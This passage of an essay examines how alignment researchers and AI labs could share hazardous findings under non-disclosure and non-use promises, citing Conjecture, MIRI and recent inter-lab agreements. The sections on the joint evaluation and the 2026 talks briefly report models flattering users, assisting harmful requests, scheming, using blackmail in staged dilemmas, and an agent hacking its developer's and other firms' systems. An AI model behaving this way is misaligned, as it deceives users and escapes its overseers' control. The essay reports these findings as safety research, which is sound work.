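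The Lightcone reader also expected outside advisers to take months over decisions that would otherwise take days, and suggested that they agree to answer within a month. The coordinator could cause similar delays, so the reader proposed deadlines there too. The coordinator would answer the same day when asked whether to share private information with someone, within two days when asked to add a collaborator to a secret project, and within five working days when asked to change a level. Without such deadlines, Ruth's team might wait so long for permission to talk to Dev that they finish the project without his help.

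Giving one person access to everything creates a different problem. The Lightcone reader thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets, and recommended that two people know them. Critics of Conjecture argued in 2023 that employees who can't see much of its work can't tell whether that work is making AI more dangerous. They added that, as far as they knew, the chief executive or a majority of the owners could abolish the policy. Someone replied that organisations change their policies all the time, which is true but doesn't help a partner that has already shared its secrets. The non-disclosure agreements are promises from Conjecture's staff to Conjecture. For Ruth to rely on another organisation's rules, that organisation would have to make its promise to her nonprofit as well.

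A reader of another copy of Conjecture's policy feared that reduced communication inside the company could do more harm than the leaks it prevented. The policy partly addresses this by letting staff freely discuss an idea that would help alignment if they think it is very unlikely to improve capabilities. But Ruth couldn't use this exception, because her team already knows that the signal makes training cheaper.

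By November 2022, Conjecture knew of no other organisation that had publicly committed to a policy like its own and only one that had done so privately, although many people had said they supported the idea. In *Orthogonal: A new agent foundations alignment organization* (2023), Leake called the policy a sensible precedent for how her new group would share information internally. That is a sign of interest, but internal rules at two organisations are not yet enough for them to share information with each other.

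*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022) proposed a more direct way to share. Researchers from any organisation, or none, would submit sensitive work to a central hub. Submitting would be easy, but readers would need approval and would be bound by contract to keep secrets. The proposer then consulted about a dozen people in the field, who thought the hub might be useful if it became popular but didn't solve their own problems. None was eager to manage access. The proposer also came to expect that people at large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway. Such a hub could have helped Ruth find Dev, but only if somebody had read her submission and known to put them in touch.

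### What someone who hears a secret owes

Dev may not think Ruth's finding is dangerous. He might consider a 5% saving trivial, or assume that every large company already has a similar trick. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that if another alignment researcher tells someone about a finding and considers it an exfohazard, the listener should not pass it on, even if the listener thinks the danger is imaginary.

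The argument for this rule is that alignment researchers disagree widely about where the danger lies, and although somebody's view is probably close to correct, nobody can be sure whose. If everyone felt free to repeat whatever seemed harmless to them, dangerous findings would leak because most people would fail to recognise them, or researchers would learn to confide only in people who already agree with them. Under the rule, Ruth can talk to Dev without first having to convince him that she is right.

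Without an exception, a stranger could stop someone from ever mentioning a common topic, such as birds, by declaring it an exfohazard. Listeners may talk about a finding if they already knew it or later discover it through their own research. With this exception, being told a secret doesn't make a listener more likely to spread it.

One commenter read the rule more broadly and objected that it would stop Dev from repeating Ruth's finding if an unrelated researcher thought it dangerous, even if Ruth was happy for him to share it. The author agreed that Dev could speak in that case, because only the views of the person who told him count. Another commenter called the rule good but fairly standard for any secret. The author mostly agreed, but thought it worth stating because people may not treat a hazard like a personal secret. They see a personal secret as belonging to the person who told it,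 but they may see a hazard as a question of fact, and feel free to talk once they have decided that the other person is mistaken.

The exception treats independent discovery as something that has either happened or not. But Dev might have been a week away from finding the signal when Ruth told him, in which case lifelong silence seems excessive. A commenter suggested that the duty should then last only a week. A more exact version in the same discussion was that the listener must not tell anyone the finding before the time when the listener would have learned it without being told.

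Suppose Ruth tells Dev about the signal in March. Dev's team had planned to study the same internal activity that summer and would probably have found the signal by September, so he must keep quiet until then. He would have no duty to keep quiet if he had already known about the signal when Ruth told him, and the duty would never end if he would never have found it.

The timed version is fair to each listener, but when several people are told, it protects the secret only until the first of them is free to share it. Suppose Ruth also tells two academics, one who would have found the signal in two years and one who never would have. Dev may publish it in September, and after that the academics' silence no longer protects it. Dev also has to estimate his own t, and if he wants to talk, he has a reason to guess an early date. The person who suggested the sliding duty was unsure how well it would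 work in practice. It would help if Dev gave Ruth his estimate, with reasons, on the day she told him.

### Using a secret, and finding it again

The author admits in a footnote that the rule makes people only "mostly safe" to confide in, because it has two gaps. One is that the rule lets listeners use the finding themselves, as Ben did with Ana's discovery. Dev could put Ruth's signal into his company's next training run without breaking the exfohazard rule.

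The other gap is that a listener may rediscover the finding because someone told them about it. Suppose Dev decides in May to investigate which training examples cause the most internal activity. The project feels like his own idea, but he might never have chosen it without his conversation with Ruth. By June he has found the signal again. He sincerely believes the exception for independent discovery applies, so he publishes, and Ruth's confiding in him turns out to have been a mistake.

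Inventors had this problem long before AI researchers did. *Seager v. Copydex Ltd* (Denning, Salmon and Winn, 1967) was about a device for holding down stair carpets. While negotiating with Copydex over a grip he had patented, Mr Seager described an alternative design and suggested calling it "Invisigrip". After the talks failed in May 1962, Copydex developed a very similar grip, gave it that name and applied for a patent on it as its own invention. The judges accepted that Copydex had used Seager's information unconsciously, but still held it liable.

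This is stricter than the exfohazard rule, under which Dev would only have to judge honestly where his idea came from. Lord Denning also considered information that is partly public and partly private. He wrote, in a passage that the legal-research company Alexi quotes, that the recipient should go to the public source, or at least be in no better position than if he had, and should not get a head start from what someone told him in confidence.

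In an earlier English case, *Terrapin v Builders Supply Co (Hayes)*, a company asked a designer who knew a competitor's confidential plans to produce a rival portable building. The judge thought the designer could not have avoided using those plans as a springboard, however hard he tried to create something new. Dev would be in much the same position if his company moved him to a team that chooses training examples. Even if he decided not to copy Ruth's method, he would still know which line of research leads to it.

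A network could reduce this problem by having members write down what they already know before they hear a finding. Dev might give a neutral person a sealed, dated summary of his research plans before Ruth told him about the signal. If the summary described the project he began in May, he would have good evidence that the discovery was his own. If it didn't, the network could presume that Ruth had influenced him. Some members would probably find this tedious, so it may be worth doing only for the most sensitive findings.

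### What a non-use promise has to add

Anyone writing non-disclosure rules can borrow a good deal from Conjecture and the law of confidence, but non-use has had much less attention. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* (2023) suggested that a safety lab or a group of labs might run a programme combining a non-disclosure agreement, a "noncompete" agreement and limits on publishing. A noncompete normally keeps someone from working for a rival or starting a competing business, which is much broader than a ban on using one finding. Dev could not sign one and keep his job at a frontier lab. A narrower promise would have to settle several points that Soares's wording leaves open.

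**Which uses does the promise bar?** The promise clearly bars skipping examples to save 5% on a frontier model. It is less clear whether Dev may use the signal to save money on a small model that his company trains only for safety experiments. Soares's wording seems to allow this, because the small model doesn't push the capabilities frontier, but a promise against making any model cheaper to train would forbid it.

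The hardest case is a safety use that also improves capabilities. Dev's company might use the signal to find the examples that teach a frontier model to deceive people, and remove them before training. If it also removes redundant examples, training takes less compute. A rule that bans only uses meant to improve capabilities would be easy to evade, since almost any change to training data can have a safety purpose. But if the rule bans every use that has that effect, members couldn't apply some of their best safety work. One compromise is to let Dev's company remove the deceptive examples but not the redundant ones, and to require approval in advance when it can't separate the two.

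The promise should also cover indirect uses, because a ban that mentions only what Dev builds would miss them. Dev could advise his company to spend more on choosing training data without explaining why. He could also save Ruth's notes where the company's AI research agents can search them, and an agent might apply the signal to a training run without any person deciding that it should.

**Does the promise bind a person or an employer?** Soares wrote about a network of people, which suggests a personal promise. Such a promise is quick to make and can still bind Dev at his next job. But his manager hasn't promised anything, and may order him to work on the problem that the signal solves. The person who proposed the central hub noticed a related difficulty. Companies doing capabilities research might regard anyone who read its contents as legally "tainted" and keep their staff away.

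A promise by Dev's company would protect him from such orders. But it would take longer to negotiate, and the company could enforce it among its engineers only by telling some of them what they must not use. Even a personal duty can lead to a lawsuit against a company. In a case over insecticidal mosquito nets that reached the UK Supreme Court, a company called Vestergaard sued the firms behind a competing net as well as individuals, and the trial judge found that a scientist had a duty not to use Vestergaard's confidential information.

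The most practical arrangement is probably a personal promise from Dev and a short one from his employer. Dev would promise not to use or reveal the signal. His company would promise not to ask him about it, assign him to work where he could hardly avoid using it, or punish him for refusing. Its executives could sign this without learning what the signal is.

**How long does it last?** The timed version of the exfohazard rule could also apply to use, so that Dev's company could adopt the signal in September, when he would have found it anyway. This would be fair to the company, but it would reward whichever lab was closest to the discovery, probably one with a large capabilities team. A fixed period, such as two years, is easier to follow and doesn't depend on anyone's guess, but every member may start using the finding on the same day. The network could review important findings shortly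 before their periods end and extend the periods for the few that still matter.

The promise should normally end when the finding becomes public, because barring members from using something that everyone else can use would achieve little. But a member who leaked the finding should not gain from the leak, so the network may want that member to wait longer than the others. American trade-secret rules offer a model. A court order against using a secret can end once the information is no longer secret, but a judge may extend the order for a reasonable time to remove a commercial advantage.

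Publication can also be partial. If an outside group published a cruder signal that saves 2%, then on Lord Denning's approach Dev's company could use the published method but not the details from Ruth that raise the saving to 5%. Members would also have to agree on what counts as public. A method in an obscure paper is available to everyone but known to very few, and Conjecture lists even a lab's interest in such a method as hazardous. A reasonable test for non-use is whether a competent engineer could reproduce the finding from sources that anyone can read. Members might still have to keep secret that a serious lab thinks the method works.

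With these choices made, Dev's promise could be fairly short:

> For two years, or until a competent engineer could reproduce the signal from public sources, I will not use it to make any AI model more capable or cheaper to train. I will not use it to advise anyone, or put it where colleagues or AI systems outside the agreed group could use it. I may use it on small models that my company trains only for safety experiments. I will ask for a ruling before any other safety use that could also improve capabilities.

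**Who rules on disputes?** Suppose Dev's company announces that its next model skips examples it has already learned. Ruth suspects the idea came from her, but the company says another team found it independently. Under Conjecture's rules, an organisation's own coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional. A coordinator employed by either Dev's company or Ruth's nonprofit would have a conflict of interest. Conjecture also requires partners to choose someone they both trust, which is a better starting point if they do so before Ruth shares anything.

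That person would need permission to read the other team's dated notes and speak to its engineers, and would have to keep what they learned confidential. American courts have treated earlier independent discovery as a complete defence in trade-secret cases, and the network could do the same if the notes show that the team had the idea before Ruth told Dev. If the team had it only afterwards, the judge would have to decide whether Dev influenced them. Ruth may also struggle to notice a hidden use, since most companies don't announce how they choose their training data.

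The judge would also need deadlines like those the Lightcone reader proposed for Conjecture's coordinator. A ruling two weeks after Ruth complains might stop the company from using the signal in its next training run, but by a year later the company would probably have released the model.

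## Choosing members and counting the cost of closed research

Even a promise as careful as Dev's depends on the person who makes it, and every new member is one more person who might break it. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74% (0.99^30). At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture concluded that secrets would leak if everyone in the company knew them.

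A network of five such groups would do much worse. With 150 people at 99% each, the chance that nobody leaks is about 22%.

| People who know the secrets | Each is 99% reliable | Each is 95% reliable | Each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 150 | 22% | 0.05% | below 0.001% |

To give 150 people the same 74% chance as the original 30, the network would need members who fail one time in 500 instead of one time in 100.

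These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another. In practice colleagues share managers, habits and chat systems, so often either several of them leak or none do. In the extreme case, each group of 30 either leaks as a whole or doesn't leak at all. If each group has a 99% chance of not leaking, five groups have a 95% chance of leaking nothing. Real groups probably fall between 22% and 95%, depending on how well each group is run and how many people it has.

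The calculation also leaves out time. If 99% is a yearly figure, 30 people are as likely to keep a secret for five years as 150 people are to keep it for one. Conjecture expected more leaks from projects that run for a long time, take up most of someone's working life, or exclude their close friends. It considered giving staff some open work alongside their secret work, and letting a trusted friend know about a project in outline. It also warned against telling romantic partners, who aren't counted among the 30, because everyone else on the project would then have to trust a person they hadn't chosen.

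Finally, the calculation covers only disclosure, so Ben would count as having kept the secret even though he quietly used Ana's discovery in his company's next model.

A finding is less likely to leak if fewer people hear it. If two people from each of five organisations hear it, the chance of no leak is 90%. But Soares wanted members to share freely, and a network that limits who hears each finding loses much of its purpose.

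### People, teams or whole companies

The simplest way to keep numbers down is to admit individuals. Conjecture's advice to its own staff suggests being careful with capabilities engineers, executives, and people who have passed on hazardous information before or don't take it seriously. The company also preferred not to employ people who find it hard to keep secrets, but it admitted that most people can't predict this about themselves. An interview question therefore won't reliably identify them.

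*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023), the source of the earlier advice on releasing interpretability work, includes short opinions from several researchers. One researcher would leave risky work to people who have given up any financial windfall from it. As a membership rule, this would exclude many employees of frontier labs because their pay often includes company shares.

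Individuals also have little control over where their work goes. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* defines research closure as an organisation's ability to keep its intellectual property within a trustworthy section and stop it getting out by default. A lone researcher can't do this in a company where colleagues read the same code and attend the same meetings.

Admitting whole organisations works for a small nonprofit with no capabilities team. Admitting a whole frontier lab would include the engineers who are not supposed to use the findings, so the natural unit within a lab is the safety team, provided it can have its own aims.

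Readers of Hobbhahn and Chan's advice argued about this in 2023, using Anthropic as their example. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had not committed to avoid advancing capabilities. Another asked why they should treat the company as a single unit when its interpretability team didn't seem to be trying to build stronger models. The first reader replied that they had predicted behaviour better by looking at the whole organisation's incentives. In their experience, claims that a team's goals are quite different from its company's tend to be wrong unless the team is very independent and mostly remote.

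A third reader doubted that managers chose the team's research directions for their usefulness to capabilities, and expected the company to influence the team mainly through hiring and culture. The first reader then described a milder pressure, which they thought was substantial but not the main one. People like to do work that excites those around them, and at an AI company the most exciting work tends to be close to making models more capable. Someone else suggested that the team could sincerely want models that are better understood and no smarter, while the company supports the team partly for a possible competitive edge.

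By this stage the readers disagreed only slightly, and they offered most of their claims as guesses. A team's intentions matter less to a network than who receives the team's findings. A team that chooses all its own projects may still present results to the whole company, and its managers may still expect it to help when a training run goes wrong. Before admitting a team, the network should ask whether the team is allowed to keep what other members tell it from the rest of its company. If not, its researchers could still join as individuals, but they should probably hear only the less sensitive findings.

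### When members change jobs

Conjecture keeps a separate list of people who have left a project but still know its secret. A network would need a similar list, which would only get longer. Suppose a group of 30 replaces six people a year and the newcomers learn the old secrets. After five years, 60 people know them. If each has a 99% chance of keeping them, the chance that all 60 do is 55%.

Some of those who leave will join companies that have made no promises. If Dev moved to a rival lab, he would still be bound by his personal promise, but the new lab wouldn't be bound by his old employer's promise not to ask him about Ruth's signal.

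A new employer can also restrict what a member contributes. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), a theorist who had lost his job at MIRI wrote that he hoped to make his research more open, but that this might depend on his next employer. A network could ask members to announce a job change in advance, and could stop sending them new findings until the new employer agrees to respect their promise.

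### Closed research at MIRI

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal by default. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*). Some of that data now exists, but it is hard to interpret.

Soares (2018) explained the decision. MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about intelligence and goals with clear ones, and he thought nobody could tell in advance what the clear ideas would make possible. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds and makes errors visible but speeds nothing up, in which case MIRI should share them widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering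 the methods that can. Soares concluded that MIRI should release its results cautiously, possibly after very long delays.

Another of his reasons was that MIRI's staff had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. The policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about publication later. Soares added that writing up half-formed ideas takes a lot of time and helps few outsiders.

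He expected a significant net speed-up, but he also expected that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, get feedback from visitors and raise money, and that it would do less to help people working elsewhere.

The effect on recruitment is unclear. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. It added three in 2018 and lowered its forecast to six to eight, but most of 2018 had passed before the announcement. It also spent heavily on recruitment, running eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 and exceeding its internship budget by about $170,000. In 2019 MIRI reported that such programmes had led to a good number of hires there and at other safety organisations. A closed group can evidently recruit if it can spend weeks with each candidate, which an informal network probably can't.

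Money was less of a problem. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in support that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI held no winter fundraiser. MIRI could fund closed research this way because a few large funders trusted it. When it appealed to the public in 2025, a reader objected that it had withheld most of its work and asked for a list of projects and their costs. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy wasn't the reason there was no such list, and that MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one.

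By the end of 2020, Soares judged that the closed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought new foundations for AI that didn't rely on today's training methods. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. The employee who answered the reader in 2025 said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but still considered it the right bet.

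Secrecy may not have caused the failure. Soares did not list it among the possible causes, and a project this ambitious could easily have failed even if the research had been open. One defender of the policy recalled that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was open, and that those who did mostly said they couldn't see how it would succeed.

Demski, who saw the policy from inside MIRI, thought secret research went significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. Soares had predicted the opposite. Demski also found it hard to see how secret work would ever affect the world. The idea at MIRI had been that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what that would be.

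*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) has the most detail on daily life under such rules. In September 2022, Kwa joined a small team that Soares mentored for about one week in six. Soares withheld most of his ideas because he thought they were close to capabilities insights. Team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed his approval to share his. Since the project aimed to teach them to think as Soares did, they often couldn't separate their ideas from his. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have had to trace which earlier ideas it came from, which discouraged them from sharing at all.

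When the team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher outside the project, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. He doubted that a breakthrough would arrive all at once, so he would have worked in the open until the results became impressive and then gone private. In 2023, Soares proposed much the same timing for interpretability research. But by the time the work goes private, outsiders already know which line of research is promising.

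Kwa's teammate Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and learned a great deal. He blamed communication problems with Soares, not secrecy, for making the project take about twice as long. Soares said he had been reluctant to give the team much of his time. This makes it hard to isolate the effects of closed research, but secrecy fairly clearly hurt the project by delaying criticism from Shlegeris.

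In 2023 MIRI changed direction, expecting to prioritise policy and public communication over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it had expected. In 2024 it closed the Agent Foundations team, the theoretical group in which Demski worked. By 2025 the employee who answered the fundraising question described closed-by-default research as a stance MIRI had adopted years before.

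Conjecture's experience would be a useful comparison. The company planned to discuss its policy with all staff every quarter, including what had gone badly. A reader asked for a public update after six months, but said Conjecture might have trouble giving one without leaking something.

### What a closed field loses

A research field grows mostly through people who read something interesting and decide to work on it, though MIRI could also pay for workshops. Hobbhahn and Chan note that academics need publications for their careers, and that conference papers show outsiders that a field exists. Some experienced academics think interpretability's aims are too ambitious, and visible results are the best way to change their minds. Newcomers also use published work to find out whether they are suited to the subject. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would be better prepared if they spent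 those years reading its research.

Closed research also hurts people already in the field. A doctoral student who read MIRI's 2018 announcement feared spending a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried, or how it failed. Disclosing failed attempts often carries little risk, because a method that didn't work gives a capabilities team less to copy. A network could release short accounts of its failures even if it kept its successes private, though it would have to check that a failed safety method isn't a promising capabilities method.

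Closing research also weakens error correction, though less obviously. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that researchers explain their work better and test it harder when they expect to publish it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the AI safety community built its own channels for sharing knowledge because traditional publishing was too slow for people who expect human-level AI soon. Readers of forum posts and drafts do much of the checking that journal referees do in other fields, so a network that closed those channels too would have to find its own critics.

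A researcher who had joined MIRI in 2018 replied in 2023 that people overestimate how much publishing research adds beyond sharing it within a local group. The researcher argued that invitation-only workshops can bring good people into the field with much less risk than research that tries to attract attention. Asked how a local group would work across several organisations, the researcher had no better idea than keeping findings within one team, but imagined a private forum where authors choose their readers, perhaps with legal agreements not to use the work for capabilities without permission. This is close to the network proposal, with a non-use promise that each author can waive.

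The reply is convincing for early theoretical ideas. Few people can judge them, and Kwa needed only one good critic. A network with members at several organisations could have supplied that critic much sooner. The reply is also convincing for a finding like Ruth's signal, which a few dozen specialists could test and use. To benefit most from this, a network could give every sensitive project at least one reader from another organisation who has no stake in the project's success.

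The case for closed research is much weaker for software tools, which, as someone argued in reply to Soares, need thousands of users to become good. Closure also defeats the purpose of research that is meant to persuade. If interpretability research produced clear evidence that a model was deceiving its developers, governments and sceptical scientists would want to examine that evidence and would have little reason to trust a private group's summary.

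The case for publishing may also weaken as the field succeeds. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's advice asked whether to release a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network. An interpretability researcher who generally favours publishing said the answer was unclear. The main reason to publish is to help other people make progress, and there would be much less progress left to make once such a tool existed.

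## What AI companies already share with one another

Since 2024, frontier labs have set up several ways to share information with one another about the safety of their models. No company has publicly promised not to use what it learns through them for capabilities research, although the text of the most important agreement is secret.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Who may see it | What recipients may do with it | After a breach |
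|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Safety policies | The public, with more detail for governments | Anything | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Six companies | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Not public | Not public |
| Joint evaluation, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to models, test results | The public, for the results | Anything, with the results | Loss of access to the models |
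| Draft testing contract, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to models on sale | The two companies | Look for weaknesses, but keep no data | Not reported |
| Planned standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Safety standards and best practices | Not specified | No limit reported | No legal penalty |

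### From Seoul to the Frontier Model Forum

The Seoul commitments came out of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a policy on which risks from its models would be intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with one another, and they could leave sensitive commercial information out of what they published. They did not promise to refrain from using one another's safety research to advance capabilities.

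The Frontier Model Forum's agreement created a working channel ten months later. The Forum had first tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It then spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

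By February 2026, the members had exchanged improved safety protocols as well as jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts about biology and computer security that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It plans to share other tools it considers too hazardous to publish.

The agreement's category of dangerous capabilities, which includes a model's ability to act autonomously, is closer to the insights that worried Soares. If a company reports that its unreleased model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the other members can prepare their defences, but they also learn that current methods are enough to build such a model. A non-use promise would be hard to apply to this knowledge, because companies cannot plan their research as if they did not have it.

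Members also use the channel for commercial purposes. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, often at a much lower cost than building an equally good model from scratch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies now share information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who do this against the companies' terms of service. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Rivals can evidently cooperate when they are all losing money to the same outsiders, but this is weak evidence that they would share a discovery that one of them could profit from alone.

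The Forum's announcements contain no non-use promise and don't mention penalties. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum enforces it, or whether it does. These gaps will matter more as information is shared with more organisations. The Forum intends to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes developers informally briefing governments about new capabilities and early test results.

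### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Both used the public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other's tests could run.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's team looked for harmful tendencies in four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An AI agent built on Claude held thousands of long simulated conversations with the models, placing them in unusual situations, and Claude scored how they behaved.

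The o3 model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, often behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as recipes for bombs and methamphetamine, when their instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. In staged dilemmas, o3 used blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%, but the team had to change the scenarios for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with Claude's.

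OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas.

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks.** They resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **False statements.** They declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether a model makes things up. OpenAI's models declined less often and were wrong more often.
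- **Scheming.** Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't run any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length. A company has a commercial motive to hide its models' reasoning even from safety testers, because a competitor could train its own model to imitate it.

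The companies compared results before publishing them, mainly to catch misunderstandings. Neither company's account of the terms includes a promise not to use the other's results, and such a promise would have had little effect once the results were public. Most of the results were of limited use to a capabilities team because they showed where a model behaved badly, not how to build a better one. The work on false statements is a partial exception, since OpenAI found it valuable to study how both companies approach the problem, and progress on it can also make a model more capable.

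Anthropic did restrict how OpenAI could use Claude, but the restriction protected Anthropic's business. Its terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service", including by training competing models, according to The American Bazaar. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to work on the forthcoming GPT-5. OpenAI said its use was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety evaluations, and OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the cut-off was unrelated to the joint evaluation, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025).

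The episode is relevant to non-use promises because a frontier lab enforced a limit on use against a direct rival within weeks of cooperating with it, and the cooperation survived. But Anthropic had an easy penalty available, since it could stop providing a service. If Dev misuses Ruth's signal, she can refuse to tell him anything else, but she can't take the signal back.

Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising. They think it is more practical to release test materials openly for any developer to use.

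### The talks of 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). This work included a plan for a joint standards body, which the companies have tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

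The companies modelled the new body on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, so a body with the same powers could impose stronger penalties than any earlier arrangement between AI companies. But nobody has yet announced what enforcement powers the new body would have.

李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the body would specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, and expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first assessments. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one to respond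 to public worry. None of the reported plans includes a promise not to use safety research to advance capabilities, and the planned tasks mostly concern what each company does with its own models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also negotiated a legally binding contract to repeat their mutual testing. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each would have had API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and that neither would have kept the other's data. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* that the companies were finalising the agreement in early 2026. It is unclear whether they concluded it before July, when an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days hacking into OpenAI's own systems and those of other firms. Both companies declined to comment.

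Of the reported terms, the ban on keeping data comes closest to a non-use promise. It would stop OpenAI from storing thousands of Claude's answers and later training a model on them, but an engineer could still remember that Claude handles a certain kind of task surprisingly well and try to work out why. The ban may be enough for test results, because most of their commercial value is in the data. But an interpretability finding like Ana's can be stated in one sentence, so deleting the files would do almost nothing to prevent its use.

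### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each company should set up four layers of control under the accord. Internal controls monitor its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it morally binding.

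At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company does nothing.

The commitments quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* include no promise to refrain from using safety research to advance capabilities. They also require very little sharing between companies, since each company reports to its own board. The exception is a commitment to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that these meetings could be the accord's most important part if they let the companies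 cooperate without breaking competition law, and that the rest of the accord adds little to what frontier companies had already promised.

The meetings could become a place to negotiate a non-use promise, though some relevant companies would be missing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House event but did not sign. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't on the Forum's list of members. It also matters who attends, because executives can commit a company not to misuse a finding, but the network Soares had in mind consists of researchers who trust one another enough to describe unfinished work.

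### Sharing only what gives little advantage

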